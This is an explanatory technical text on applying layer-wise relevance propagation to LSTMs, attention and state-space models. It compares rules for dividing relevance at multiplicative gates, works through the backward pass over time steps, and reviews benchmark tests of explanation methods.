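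The sigmoid is a likely reason. LRP must pass a gate's relevance on to the weighted sum behind the gate, which causes the same problem as starting from a probability. A gate can have sizeable relevance while its sum is close to zero, so the shares can become huge. Achtibat and colleagues describe this instability for the softmax function inside a transformer, which is also positive when its inputs are zero. When they passed relevance through it unchanged, the values in one example reached the order of $10^{15}$.

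LRP-0 also reverses the signs of the inputs' shares at every gate below 0.5, as it does for a probability below 0.5, because their contributions sum to a negative number. With contributions of +1 and −3, for example, the +1 input pushed the gate open but gets the negative share.

The remedy that Achtibat and colleagues use for softmax carries over to a sigmoid, since a sigmoid is a softmax over two scores, one of which is fixed at zero. Each contribution $a_j w_{jg}$ to the gate's sum then receives

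$$R_{j\leftarrow g} = a_j w_{jg}\,(1-a_g)\,R_g$$

and a bias term takes whatever is left over.

| Contributions to the gate | Gate | Relevance to divide | LRP-0 | Softmax rule applied to the sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, −3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 | 0.44, −1.32 |
| +1, −0.99 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 50, −49.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |

The relevance scores now have the right signs and don't explode, but the input scores no longer add up to the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues tested their rule in transformers, so applying it to an LSTM is an extrapolation.

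With the usual rules, the analyst has to choose between a stable map that leaves out inputs acting through gates and a much less reliable map that may include them. Signal-take-all is the better default for a standard LSTM, but its zeros need checking because an input with no relevance may still control how much the others count. A simple check is occlusion, which means blanking out an input with near-zero relevance. If the score changes a lot, the input may well be working through a gate.

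The problem probably extends beyond specially built cells. In arithmetic tests on standard LSTMs, signal-take-all gave worse results as Arras and colleagues added memory cells. They take this as a hint that gates may also store the input values.

### Products in attention and state-space models

Newer architectures also multiply values that depend on the input, so researchers have had to make the same choice there. In a transformer, attention computes a weight for each pair of positions and uses these weights to average value vectors. The attention weight resembles a gate, and the value vector resembles a signal. Ali and colleagues (2022) treated the attention weights as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all and means that no relevance reaches the queries and keys, the vectors from which the network computes the weights.

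Achtibat and colleagues instead divide the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. They use the epsilon rule to split an output's relevance among the products that make it up, then halve each product's share. To compare methods, they removed tokens (words or pieces of words) once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better.

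| Model and task | Attention weights held constant | AttnLRP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia text | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |

The gain was large for the language model and small for the image model. AttnLRP also has its own rule for softmax, without which relevance could not pass back from the attention weights, so the gain does not come from the product rule alone.

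Selective state-space models are closer to the LSTM, since they are recurrent. The best known is Mamba, whose hidden state follows

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input at each step, so they work much like a forget gate, an input gate and an output gate. A further gate then multiplies the result. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of rule in the same network. It holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, as in the signal-take-all rule, and divides relevance equally at the final gate.

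They tested these choices with a similar deletion score, using a Mamba language model on film reviews and a vision version on ImageNet:

| Treatment | Film reviews | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, equal halves at the final gate | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Signal-take-all at the final gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No correction at the final gate, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| No correction in the state-space part | 0.577 | 0.144 |

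At the final gate, assigning all the relevance to the signal did worse than leaving the relevance doubled. The opposite was true for standard LSTMs, and the type of gate may explain the difference. Mamba's final gate uses the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, rather than a plain sigmoid. SiLU is zero when its input is zero, so relevance can pass back through it without the instability described above. It also has no upper limit, so the gate can carry content of its own and not just a fraction between 0 and 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give a different reason for preferring halves, which is that halving better preserves the direction of the gradient.

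Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a gate has since become common in language models. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, lists this rule for multiplicative gates. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies it to the gated layers of current models, including the input gates of Gemma-4.

MambaLRP still has the Moneybag problem in its state-space part, because an input that acts only through $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ or $C_t$ gets no relevance for it. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, address this for VMamba, an image model. They explain how far the score differs from the score for a reference input, rather than the score itself. With $a_g^0$ and $a_s^0$ as the reference values of two factors, and $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_s$ as the changes from them, the shares are

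$$R_g = a_s^0\,\Delta_g + \tfrac12 \Delta_g\Delta_s, \qquad R_s = a_g^0\,\Delta_s + \tfrac12 \Delta_g\Delta_s$$

These add up to the change in the product. The two older rules follow from the formula with different reference values. If both reference values are zero, each factor gets half the product. If the gate's reference is its actual value and the signal's is zero, the signal gets the whole product. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing which reference to compare the product with.

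For the coin counter, a natural reference is an episode with neither bag nor coins, where the gate is 0.1 and the signal is 0. Collecting a coin after the bag raises the product from 0 to 0.9. The formula assigns 0.4 of this to the gate and 0.5 to the coin, so the bag gets credit only for opening the gate further.

Kakati and Puhan's method scored significantly higher than MambaLRP on both VMamba models they tested when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but about the same when they used blurred pixels. Much of its advantage therefore depends on how the test removes an input.

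*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also explains a difference from a reference, in which special tokens mask the part of the prompt under study. It passes contributions through the gates of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that some language models combine with attention. One gate controls how much earlier memory the layer keeps, and another controls how strongly it writes new content. On a model with such layers, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace, a recent alternative, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. These results compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the gates.

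No LRP method seems to have been published yet for xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) shows that xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet can all be written as a memory with input and forget gates, so the existing product rules are a starting point. The results from Mamba suggest testing these rules separately at each type of gate.

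## Carrying relevance back through time and checking the sum

LRP can carry relevance from an LSTM classifier's score back to its first input using a rule for weighted sums and a rule for products. The steps below use the epsilon rule for sums and signal-take-all for products, as Arras and colleagues do for standard LSTMs. The formulas omit the stabiliser.

### The complete backward pass

$R(\cdot)$ denotes the relevance of a quantity in the LSTM equations, and $n_t = W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z$ is the sum that enters the tanh of the cell input. Relevance propagation starts at the last time step, $t = T$.

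1. Divide the score $S$ among the final cell outputs. Output $j$ gets its contribution, $v_j\, y_{T,j}$, and the output bias keeps $b$.
2. Pass the relevance of each cell output $y_t$ to its cell state $c_t$. The output gate gets nothing, and relevance goes through the tanh unchanged.
3. Add the relevance that $c_t$ has already received from the next cell state, $c_{t+1}$. At the last step there is none.
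4. Split the total between the new content and the old memory. The input and forget gates get nothing, so $z_t$ and $c_{t-1}$ receive everything:

$$R(z_t) = \frac{i_t z_t}{c_t}\,R(c_t), \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t)$$

5. Pass the relevance of $z_t$ unchanged through its tanh and divide it among the current features, the previous cell outputs and the bias. With $k$ running over the memory cells, feature $d$ and previous output $j$ receive

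$$R_{t,d} = \sum_k \frac{W_{z,kd}\,x_{t,d}}{n_{t,k}}\,R(z_{t,k}), \qquad R(y_{t-1,j}) = \sum_k \frac{U_{z,kj}\,y_{t-1,j}}{n_{t,k}}\,R(z_{t,k})$$

6. Move to step $t-1$ and repeat from step 2, until the first time step is done.

Relevance therefore travels back both directly from one cell state to the one before and through the recurrent weights $U_z$ to the previous cell outputs. Of the LSTM's eight weight matrices, only $W_z$ and $U_z$ appear in the backward pass. The other six belong to the gates and affect the map only through the gates' values. If a classifier averages the cell outputs of all time steps instead of using only the last output, every $y_t$ receives a share of the score in step 1.

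The result is one value per feature and time step. A word enters the film-review LSTM as a list of 60 numbers that mean nothing individually, so Arras and colleagues add up their relevances to get one value per word:

$$R_t = \sum_d R_{t,d}$$

Summing the relevance of all features at each hour preserves the total but can hide contributions of opposite sign. If heart rate has a relevance of +3 and blood pressure −3 at the same hour, they cancel, and the sum looks as if neither mattered. With clinical data it is safer to keep the full grid of features and hours and use the sums only as an overview.

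The film-review classifier is bidirectional. One LSTM reads the sentence forward, another reads it backward, and the output layer uses the final cell outputs of both. Step 1 divides the score among both sets of outputs. Steps 2 to 6 then run separately in each LSTM, and each word's relevance is the sum of its two values. The backward-reading LSTM sees the last word first, so its values must be reversed into sentence order before the addition.

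### Forget gates and early inputs

For a single memory cell, the direct route between cell states gives a simple formula if we assume, as Arras and colleagues do in their chapter on LSTMs, that the cell input depends only on the current input. This assumption closes the second route. Let $m_t = i_t z_t$ be the amount added to memory at step $t$, and let $\kappa = R(c_T)/c_T$ be the relevance per unit of the final cell state.

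At the last step, the split gives $m_T$ a relevance of $\kappa\, m_T$ and the previous cell state $\kappa f_T c_{T-1}$. The relevance per unit of $c_{T-1}$ is therefore $\kappa f_T$. One step further back it is $\kappa f_T f_{T-1}$, and so on, which gives

$$R(m_t) = \kappa\; m_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s$$

Every later forget gate shrinks the relevance of an earlier addition. Suppose three steps add 1.0, −0.4 and 0.5 to an empty memory, with forget gates of 0.9 and 0.5 at steps 2 and 3. (A standard cell can only come close to adding 1.0, because tanh and the gate both stay below 1.)

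| Step | Added | Forget gate | Cell state | Product of later gates | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 0.75, the final cell state. The first addition was twice as large as the last, yet it ends up with a smaller share. If the relevance to divide differs from 0.75, all three shares scale by the same factor.

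Over a long sequence the product can become tiny:

| Forget gate at every step | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

### Real forgetting or an artefact?

The decay in the formula reflects the forward pass, which contains the same products, so an input that the network has forgotten should get little relevance. In the example, the first addition contributes 0.45 to the final cell state of 0.75, and removing it while keeping the gates fixed would leave 0.30.

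A map can still lean toward the end of the sequence for other reasons, one of which is an artefact of the epsilon rule. If the rule absorbs relevance at the addition that updates the memory cell, it does so again at every time step. Suppose a cell holds 0.1 unchanged for 100 steps, with the forget gate fully open. A stabiliser of 0.001 passes back 0.1/0.101 of the relevance at each step, so only 37% reaches the start. On the map, this looks the same as a forget gate of 0.99. A cell that holds 1.0 loses only about 10%, so the stabiliser also changes the balance of relevance between cells. Using no stabiliser at this addition, or a far smaller one, fixes the problem.

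Under signal-take-all, an early input that acted through a gate also gets no credit for it, however much it mattered. Late inputs sometimes repeat early ones too, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) describe in *RUDDER* as the "explaining away" problem. They wanted to find which actions in a long episode had earned a reward at the end. But if the last state already records everything earned so far, a network can predict the reward from that state alone, and the actions responsible get no credit. The same can happen with hospital records when each visit carries forward a list of diagnoses. A map that favours the last visit may be correct about the network and still reveal little about when the important event took place.

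Bidirectional networks offer a rough check on whether relevance collects at the end of each reading, because their two halves read in opposite directions. If it did, the two halves would favour opposite ends of the sentence, and the combined map would be roughly symmetric. In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues measured where the absolute relevance fell in 1,104 review sentences of at least 19 words. They found near-symmetry only for the "neutral" class, where most of the relevance belonged to the last steps of either reading. For the other four classes, the second half of the sentence received more relevance than the first. They suggest that reviewers tend to put their strongest judgments at the end, which would make the asymmetry a feature of the text rather than the method.

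### Vanishing saliency

Gradients fade over time too, and for more reasons than the forget gates. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied saliency, the absolute gradient of the score with respect to each input. They argue that an LSTM's saliency vanishes toward the start of a sequence, because each step back multiplies it by roughly

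$$o_t\,(1-\tanh^2(c_t))\,f_t$$

This overstates the loss along the memory. The cell state passes to the next step without going through the output gate or the tanh, so only $f_t$ applies at every step, and the other two factors apply once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell state of 1, the product of all three factors is 0.21 per step, compared with 0.99 for the memory alone.

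Their experiments used sequences of 100 time steps and 100 features, filled with random noise. In a block of features and time steps, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then measured the overlap between the saliency map and the block, where 1 is perfect:

| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with input-cell attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
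| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

Only the second row helps us evaluate saliency maps, because the network there clearly used the middle block. In the first row, the LSTM was close to guessing, so it had not learned to use the block.

But the measure may partly explain the zero, because it compares the size of the raw gradients with the size of the inputs. A map with the right pattern but small values would also have an overlap close to zero. Averaging the cell outputs over all time steps gives every input a short path to the score. This raised accuracy on the early block to 99.9%, but the overlap was still only 0.007. Averaging over 100 steps also divides each step's direct gradient by 100, which would explain much of the low overlap.

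The brain-scan experiment is more convincing. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person had performed in a scanner, using scans taken during the task and then at rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient tenth of features came from that period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that ranked highest for a different network, one with input-cell attention, lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM's own saliency map had missed inputs it relied on.

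At every step, input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which creates a direct path from the last step to every input. It produces better maps by changing the network, so it can't help explain an LSTM already in use.

Ismail and colleagues did not test LRP, so it is unclear how far these results apply to it. They chose saliency to stand in for the more complex methods, citing the proof by Ancona and colleagues that the epsilon rule amounts to a modified gradient. But LRP passes much more back through a saturated tanh than the gradient does, so it should fade less than saliency, although the forget gates affect both. The size of the difference is unknown.

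### LSTM cells designed for LRP

Arras and colleagues also tried to remove the difficulties at their source. In their chapter, they redesigned the memory cell for tasks like the one in *RUDDER*, where credit for a late reward has to go back over a long episode:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad y_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

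The constants $a_g$ and $a_h$, which take values between 1 and 4, set the scale. The forget gate is gone, so relevance no longer decays along the memory. The cell input is always positive, so additions to memory can't cancel each other. New data enter only through $z_t$, and the gates depend only on earlier cell outputs. Each sequence starts with an empty memory.

A memory that never shrinks can keep growing even when the input is zero. With $a_g = 2$ and no bias, a zero input still adds $2\sigma(0) = 1$ whenever the input gate is fully open, so 100 such steps would add 100 and saturate the tanh. To prevent this, Arras and colleagues initialize the cell input with a negative bias, between −1 and −5, and also give the input gate a negative bias. With a cell input bias of −5, the same 100 steps add only 1.3.

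That bias can reverse the sign of the relevance assigned to individual features. Suppose the features contribute +3 to a cell input whose bias is −5. The sum is −2, so LRP-0 gives the features −1.5 times the relevance of $z_t$, even though they raised $z_t$. An analyst who needs only one value per time step can avoid this by stopping at $z_t$ and adding up its relevance over the memory cells, since $z_t$ depends only on the current input.

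A second version also drops the output gate, because that gate can hide stored content and reveal it later. The Moneybag experiment uses this cell. The third version has no gates, and its final memory is the sum of the cell inputs. Arras and colleagues say that it can still solve sequential problems, because different cells can specialise in different time steps. But under their equations, swapping two inputs leaves the final memory unchanged, so the network can take order into account only if the inputs themselves contain the time.

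All three versions require training a new model. Arras and colleagues expect the simplified LSTM to solve many of the same problems, perhaps with more memory cells, but they did not compare its accuracy with a standard LSTM's. That comparison is worth making for a new classifier, because if the simplified LSTM is equally accurate, its relevance maps have fewer possible sources of error.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered using LRP to divide up the reward but preferred a method without a backward pass. They objected that a step's share under LRP also depends on what happens later, which can make the shares vary a lot between episodes. Instead, they train the network to predict the final reward at every time step and credit each step with the change in the prediction. If the predictions run 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the steps get 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The same calculation works for a classifier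 that predicts at every hour of a hospital stay. It shows when the prediction changed, but not how the final score divides among the inputs.

### LRP as a gradient calculation

Programs for training neural networks already send gradients backward through every layer, and with two changes the same machinery computes LRP. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which each activation function's slope gives way to its output divided by its input. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes most LRP methods in similar terms, as a chain rule with modified derivatives. For an LSTM, the second change is to treat the gates as constants. In PyTorch, a common Python library, the core of one time step then looks like this:

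```python
def tanh_lrp(n):
    ratio = torch.where(n.abs() < 1e-6, torch.ones_like(n), torch.tanh(n) / n)
    return n * ratio.detach()

i, f, o = i.detach(), f.detach(), o.detach()
c = i * tanh_lrp(n) + f * c
y = o * tanh_lrp(c)
```

`detach` makes PyTorch treat a value as a constant, which changes the gradients but not the predictions. After a backward pass from the score, each input's relevance is its value times its gradient.

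With the gates and ratios fixed, the whole LSTM becomes a linear function of its inputs, biases and initial state, so their contributions add up exactly to the score. The ratio for tanh never exceeds 1, so the calculation needs no stabiliser, which removes the artificial decay described above. Other rules for the weighted connections take a little more work. Montavon and colleagues show how to build alpha-1-beta-0 from a library's own forward and gradient routines, using a copy of the layer that keeps only the positive weights. This shortcut fails for tanh layers.

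Ancona and colleagues left out the second change when they tested LSTMs, although their proof covers only networks "without multiplicative units". Ordinary gradients count every product twice, and the excess builds up over time. If a memory holds its content for 100 steps, LRP should pass its relevance $R$ back to the step where the content entered. Ordinary gradients do that but also assign $R$ to each of the 100 forget gates, for a total of $101R$.

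The extra relevance then passes through the gates' sigmoids, where it can explode. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful maps in networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspected the same cause.

Arras and colleagues consider the LSTM results inconclusive because conservation was broken. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* takes them as a sign that LRP works badly when gates are involved, so it uses signal-take-all. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT also failed on LSTMs, but it performed about as well as LRP once the 2018 study combined it with signal-take-all. This suggests that the treatment of products was at least a large part of the problem.

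### Software

Arras and colleagues released their LSTM code with the 2017 paper and adapted it in 2019 to compare product rules. The code follows the numbered steps above and is the simplest starting point for a standard LSTM.

Zennit, the PyTorch library by Anders and colleagues, attaches a rule to each module, PyTorch's term for a building block such as a linear layer, so that computing the gradient returns relevance instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a similar technique for image networks. PyTorch's standard LSTM is a single module, so Zennit can't attach rules to the gates and memory inside it. The analyst has to rebuild the LSTM from smaller modules with the same weights. A Zennit tool called a canonizer can make such replacements temporarily, but someone still has to write the LSTM version. Anders and colleagues consider the libraries iNNvestigate and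 Captum harder to adapt to new LRP rules.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which works on individual operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. A network needs no special code if DynamicLRP has rules for all its operations. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models, including Llama, Whisper and Mamba. On the image network VGG16, it scored 1.77 in a deletion test, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, but it was about a quarter slower and used more memory.

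DynamicLRP handles missing values with what it calls "promises". To split relevance across an addition, LRP needs the two numbers that were added. PyTorch does not store them, because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones the split, searches further back for stored values, recomputes the missing numbers and then carries out the split. An LSTM updates its memory with an addition at every time step, so a long record would need many promises.

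None of the 15 models was an LSTM or GRU, and the list of supported operations includes neither sigmoid nor tanh. Adding them would probably be easy, but the addition rule needs more care. Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to absolute size, which changes the shares in the three-step example from 0.45, −0.2 and 0.5 to 0.17, 0.08 and 0.5. The total is still 0.75, but the second input now appears to support a score that it lowered. The signed version of the rule is therefore a better choice when using DynamicLRP on an LSTM.

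### Auditing the total

Any implementation should pass a simple test before anyone looks at its maps: does all the relevance add up to the score? With the steps above, the full account is

$$S = \sum_{t,d} R_{t,d} \;+\; R(b) \;+\; \sum_t R_t(b_z) \;+\; R(c_0) + R(y_0) \;+\; A$$

where $R(b)$ is the share of the output bias, $R_t(b_z)$ is the share of the cell input's bias at step $t$, and $A$ is the relevance that the stabiliser absorbed. If the explanation started from a probability or a difference between two scores, that number replaces $S$.

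The three-step example can serve as a test. The cell has an output gate of 0.8, an output weight of 2.5 and an output bias of 0.3, so the score is 0.8 × 2.5 × tanh(0.75) + 0.3 = 1.57. The sums entering the cell input are 4.0, −0.6 and 0.8, each including a bias of 0.2. There are no recurrent connections and no stabiliser.

| Recipient | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
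| Inputs | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Cell input's bias | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Output bias | | | | 0.30 |
| Initial state | | | | 0 |
| Score | | | | 1.57 |

The inputs account for only 58% of the score because the biases account for the rest. A large gap between the input total and the score can therefore occur in a correct calculation. If a gap remains after counting everything that received relevance, the calculation contains an error.

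This accounting takes little computation with the gradient method. Multiplying each bias by its gradient gives its relevance summed over all time steps, and multiplying the initial state by its gradient gives the initial state's relevance. PyTorch's LSTM has two bias vectors for the cell input, and both contribute. With the epsilon rule, a neuron with sum $n$ and relevance $R$ adds $R\,\varepsilon/(|n|+\varepsilon)$ to $A$. Running LRP again with a smaller stabiliser shows whether this term matters.

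Most LSTMs start each sequence with a cell state and output of zero, which can't receive any relevance. Some programs instead carry the state over from the previous stretch of a long recording. The initial state can then receive a large share of the relevance, which means much of the evidence came from before the start of the map.

If the relevances do not add up to the score, checking the sum at every time step will locate the fault. Just before the backward pass moves from step $t$ to step $t-1$, the relevance at $y_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, plus everything that inputs, biases and the stabiliser have received so far, should equal the score. If the total jumps at every step, the program is probably counting a product's relevance twice, once for each factor. If the total is wrong from the start, the program may have begun with a probability instead of the score, or left dropout (the random switching-off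 of neurons during training) active, so that the stored activations belong to a different prediction. With an alpha-beta rule, the analyst should also record the sum of the absolute relevances.

Even when the relevance adds up correctly, a large bias share is worth investigating, and padding is a common cause. Programs often fill short records with zeros to make them all the same length. A zero input gets no relevance, but at every padded step the bias can still add to the memory while the forget gate shrinks what the real data left there. If the padding comes at the end, a short record can lose most of its relevance to the bias. Reading out the cell output at the last real time step fixes this. It does not fix a related problem with standardised data, where a heart rate exactly at the average becomes zero and so gets no relevance, even if the normal heart rate led the network to predict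 low risk.

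## Testing a map where the right answer is known

A relevance map can look wrong for two reasons. LRP may have divided the score badly, or the classifier may have relied on inputs it should have ignored, in which case the odd-looking map is correct. If a map for a sepsis model highlights the hour of admission, a reader cannot tell from the map alone which of these happened.

Researchers can test relevance maps on tasks whose solution they know in advance. They train a network until it makes almost no errors, which largely rules out a fault in the model, and then check whether the map highlights the inputs that determine the answer. The test is strongest when no network could solve the task without those inputs. If several inputs carry the same information, the network can succeed by using only one, and a map that leaves out the rest may be right.

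### Adding and subtracting two numbers

An arithmetic task determines which inputs a network must use. In their 2019 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each time step has two slots, one of which holds a number. The two relevant numbers are in the first slot, and the distractors are in the second. Earlier versions of the task flagged the relevant numbers with separate markers, but Arras and colleagues avoided these because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

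Each task used 50 LSTMs, trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Each LSTM had one memory cell and 17 learned parameters, and the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. In a correct map, each of the two numbers that matter has relevance equal to its value, negated if the network subtracts it, and the distractors have zero relevance.

The table shows, in per cent, how closely each method came to the right answer. The correlations compare relevance with the first and second numbers, and the share is the proportion of absolute relevance that fell on those two steps. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the memory into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else.

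| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.995, 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, equal halves | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Gradient×Input | 99.96, 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
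| Occlusion | 99.99, 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997, 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |

Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of it on the two relevant numbers. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules did no better than that.

Testing only addition would not have revealed the failures of occlusion and contextual decomposition. A network can add numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract them it must store which came first, and it uses its gates for this. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because it approximates the gates with straight lines, which is inaccurate when a gate is close to 0 or 1.

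They blame occlusion's failure on unfamiliar inputs. Every training input contained two relevant numbers, so the network's output when one is missing means little. That may explain the weak correlation with the second number, but not why three quarters of the relevance fell on the distractors, since blanking a distractor leaves both relevant numbers in place. The blanked step itself may be the problem, because every step in training contained a number.

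Gradient×Input passes both tests because the correct output is a linear function of the inputs. If a network has learned to subtract accurately, a small increase in the first number raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient is 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs gives the correct relevance whatever happens inside the network. The test therefore cannot show how well Gradient×Input explains a score that is not linear in the inputs, and on film reviews it did clearly worse than signal-take-all. The test is more demanding for LRP, because LRP's relevance shares depend on the network's internal values.

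The good result for signal-take-all also comes from the smallest possible LSTM, and the results got worse with more memory cells. Arras and colleagues add that gates can store the numbers even in the addition task, if the numbers are all positive. The sentiment LSTM has a hidden layer of 60, so the near-perfect correlations in the table don't show how accurate its maps are.

### Finding the zeros among digits

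Yang and colleagues checked their LRP code on an artificial task before applying it to data from patients with breast cancer. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 sequences of 1 to 32 handwritten digit images to decide whether each sequence contained a zero. It classified 97.2% of 1,000 new sequences correctly, averaged over five runs.

They summed the relevance over the pixels of each digit and measured how well this sum separated the zeros from the other digits. The AUROC (also called the AUC) was 0.987. The AUPRC, which is stricter when zeros are rare, was 0.935.

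In one sequence, a 6 that looked very much like a 0 received high relevance, probably because the network mistook it for a 0. This lowers the map's AUROC, even though the map seems to show correctly that the 6 influenced the network.

Redundancy is also a problem, because one zero is enough to settle the answer. In a sequence with three zeros, the network's output could depend on only the first, and a faithful map would then miss the other two. And because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it would stay the same if the relevance of every zero were ten times too large. The experiment is still a good check on the software. Yang and colleagues used the same code for the digits and the patients, so a serious bug in the backward pass would probably have shown up in the digit results.

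### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Relevance maps are harder to score on real text because nobody can say exactly which words a classifier should use. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduces two ways to approximate the answer without human labels.

The first test used documents made by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them in groups of ten. The texts were Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. If a classifier assigns a mixed document to "electronics", the most relevant word should come from a sentence posted in the electronics group. In the second test, a network read the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, the most relevant word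 should be the verb's subject.

LRP used the epsilon rule and signal-take-all. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the classifier on 3,000 random snippets of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. The quasi-LSTM replaces most of the recurrent computation with convolutions. The table shows how often each method's most relevant word was in the right place, in per cent:

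| Test | Network | LRP | Gradient×Input | Occlusion | LIMSSE | Random word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | GRU | 92 | 88 | 80 | 94 | 69 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 91 | 81 | 74 | 93 | 70 |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 86 | 86 | 61 | 91 | 66 |
| Newsgroups | GRU | 82 | 79 | 78 | 85 | 20 |
| Newsgroups | LSTM | 79 | 59 | 60 | 83 | 22 |
| Newsgroups | Convolutional | 89 | 89 | 82 | 89 | 21 |
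| Verb agreement | GRU | 90 | 81 | 91 | 62 | 27 |
| Verb agreement | LSTM | 86 | 73 | 86 | 67 | 27 |
| Verb agreement | Quasi-LSTM | 91 | 56 | 86 | 63 | 27 |

LRP and Gradient×Input score the same on the convolutional networks, as theory predicts for networks with ReLU and max-pooling. On the LSTMs, LRP scores 10 to 20 percentage points higher. LIMSSE scores highest on the mixed documents. It does poorly on verbs because a six-word snippet is often too short to include both the subject and the place where the verb belongs.

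Unlike LRP, occlusion requires choosing how many words to blank at once, and its score depends heavily on that choice. Blanking seven neighbouring words instead of one raised its score for the LSTM on Yelp from 74% to 93%, but lowered it on verb agreement from 86% to 63%.

The scores should be compared with the right baseline. A random word does surprisingly well on Yelp because there are only two classes and the predicted class usually supplies more of the sentences. For verbs, always choosing the last word before the verb scores 66%, since that word is often the subject. LRP's 86% on the LSTM looks good against this rule, but less so than against the 27% baseline, and LIMSSE barely beats the rule.

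In the Yelp tests, applying Gradient×Input to the convolutional network's probability instead of its class score raised the method's accuracy from 86% to 95%. Poerner and colleagues think that training a network on two classes does little to keep them separate, so some of the evidence for one class ends up in the other's score. LRP started from the score of one class in these tests, and starting from the difference between the two scores might have helped it for the same reason, but they did not try this.

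Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that their answer keys are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good sign of a plural but earns no point. They recommend using the scores to compare methods rather than to measure accuracy. Even the comparisons can mislead if one method tends to highlight the words people expect, whether or not the network uses them.

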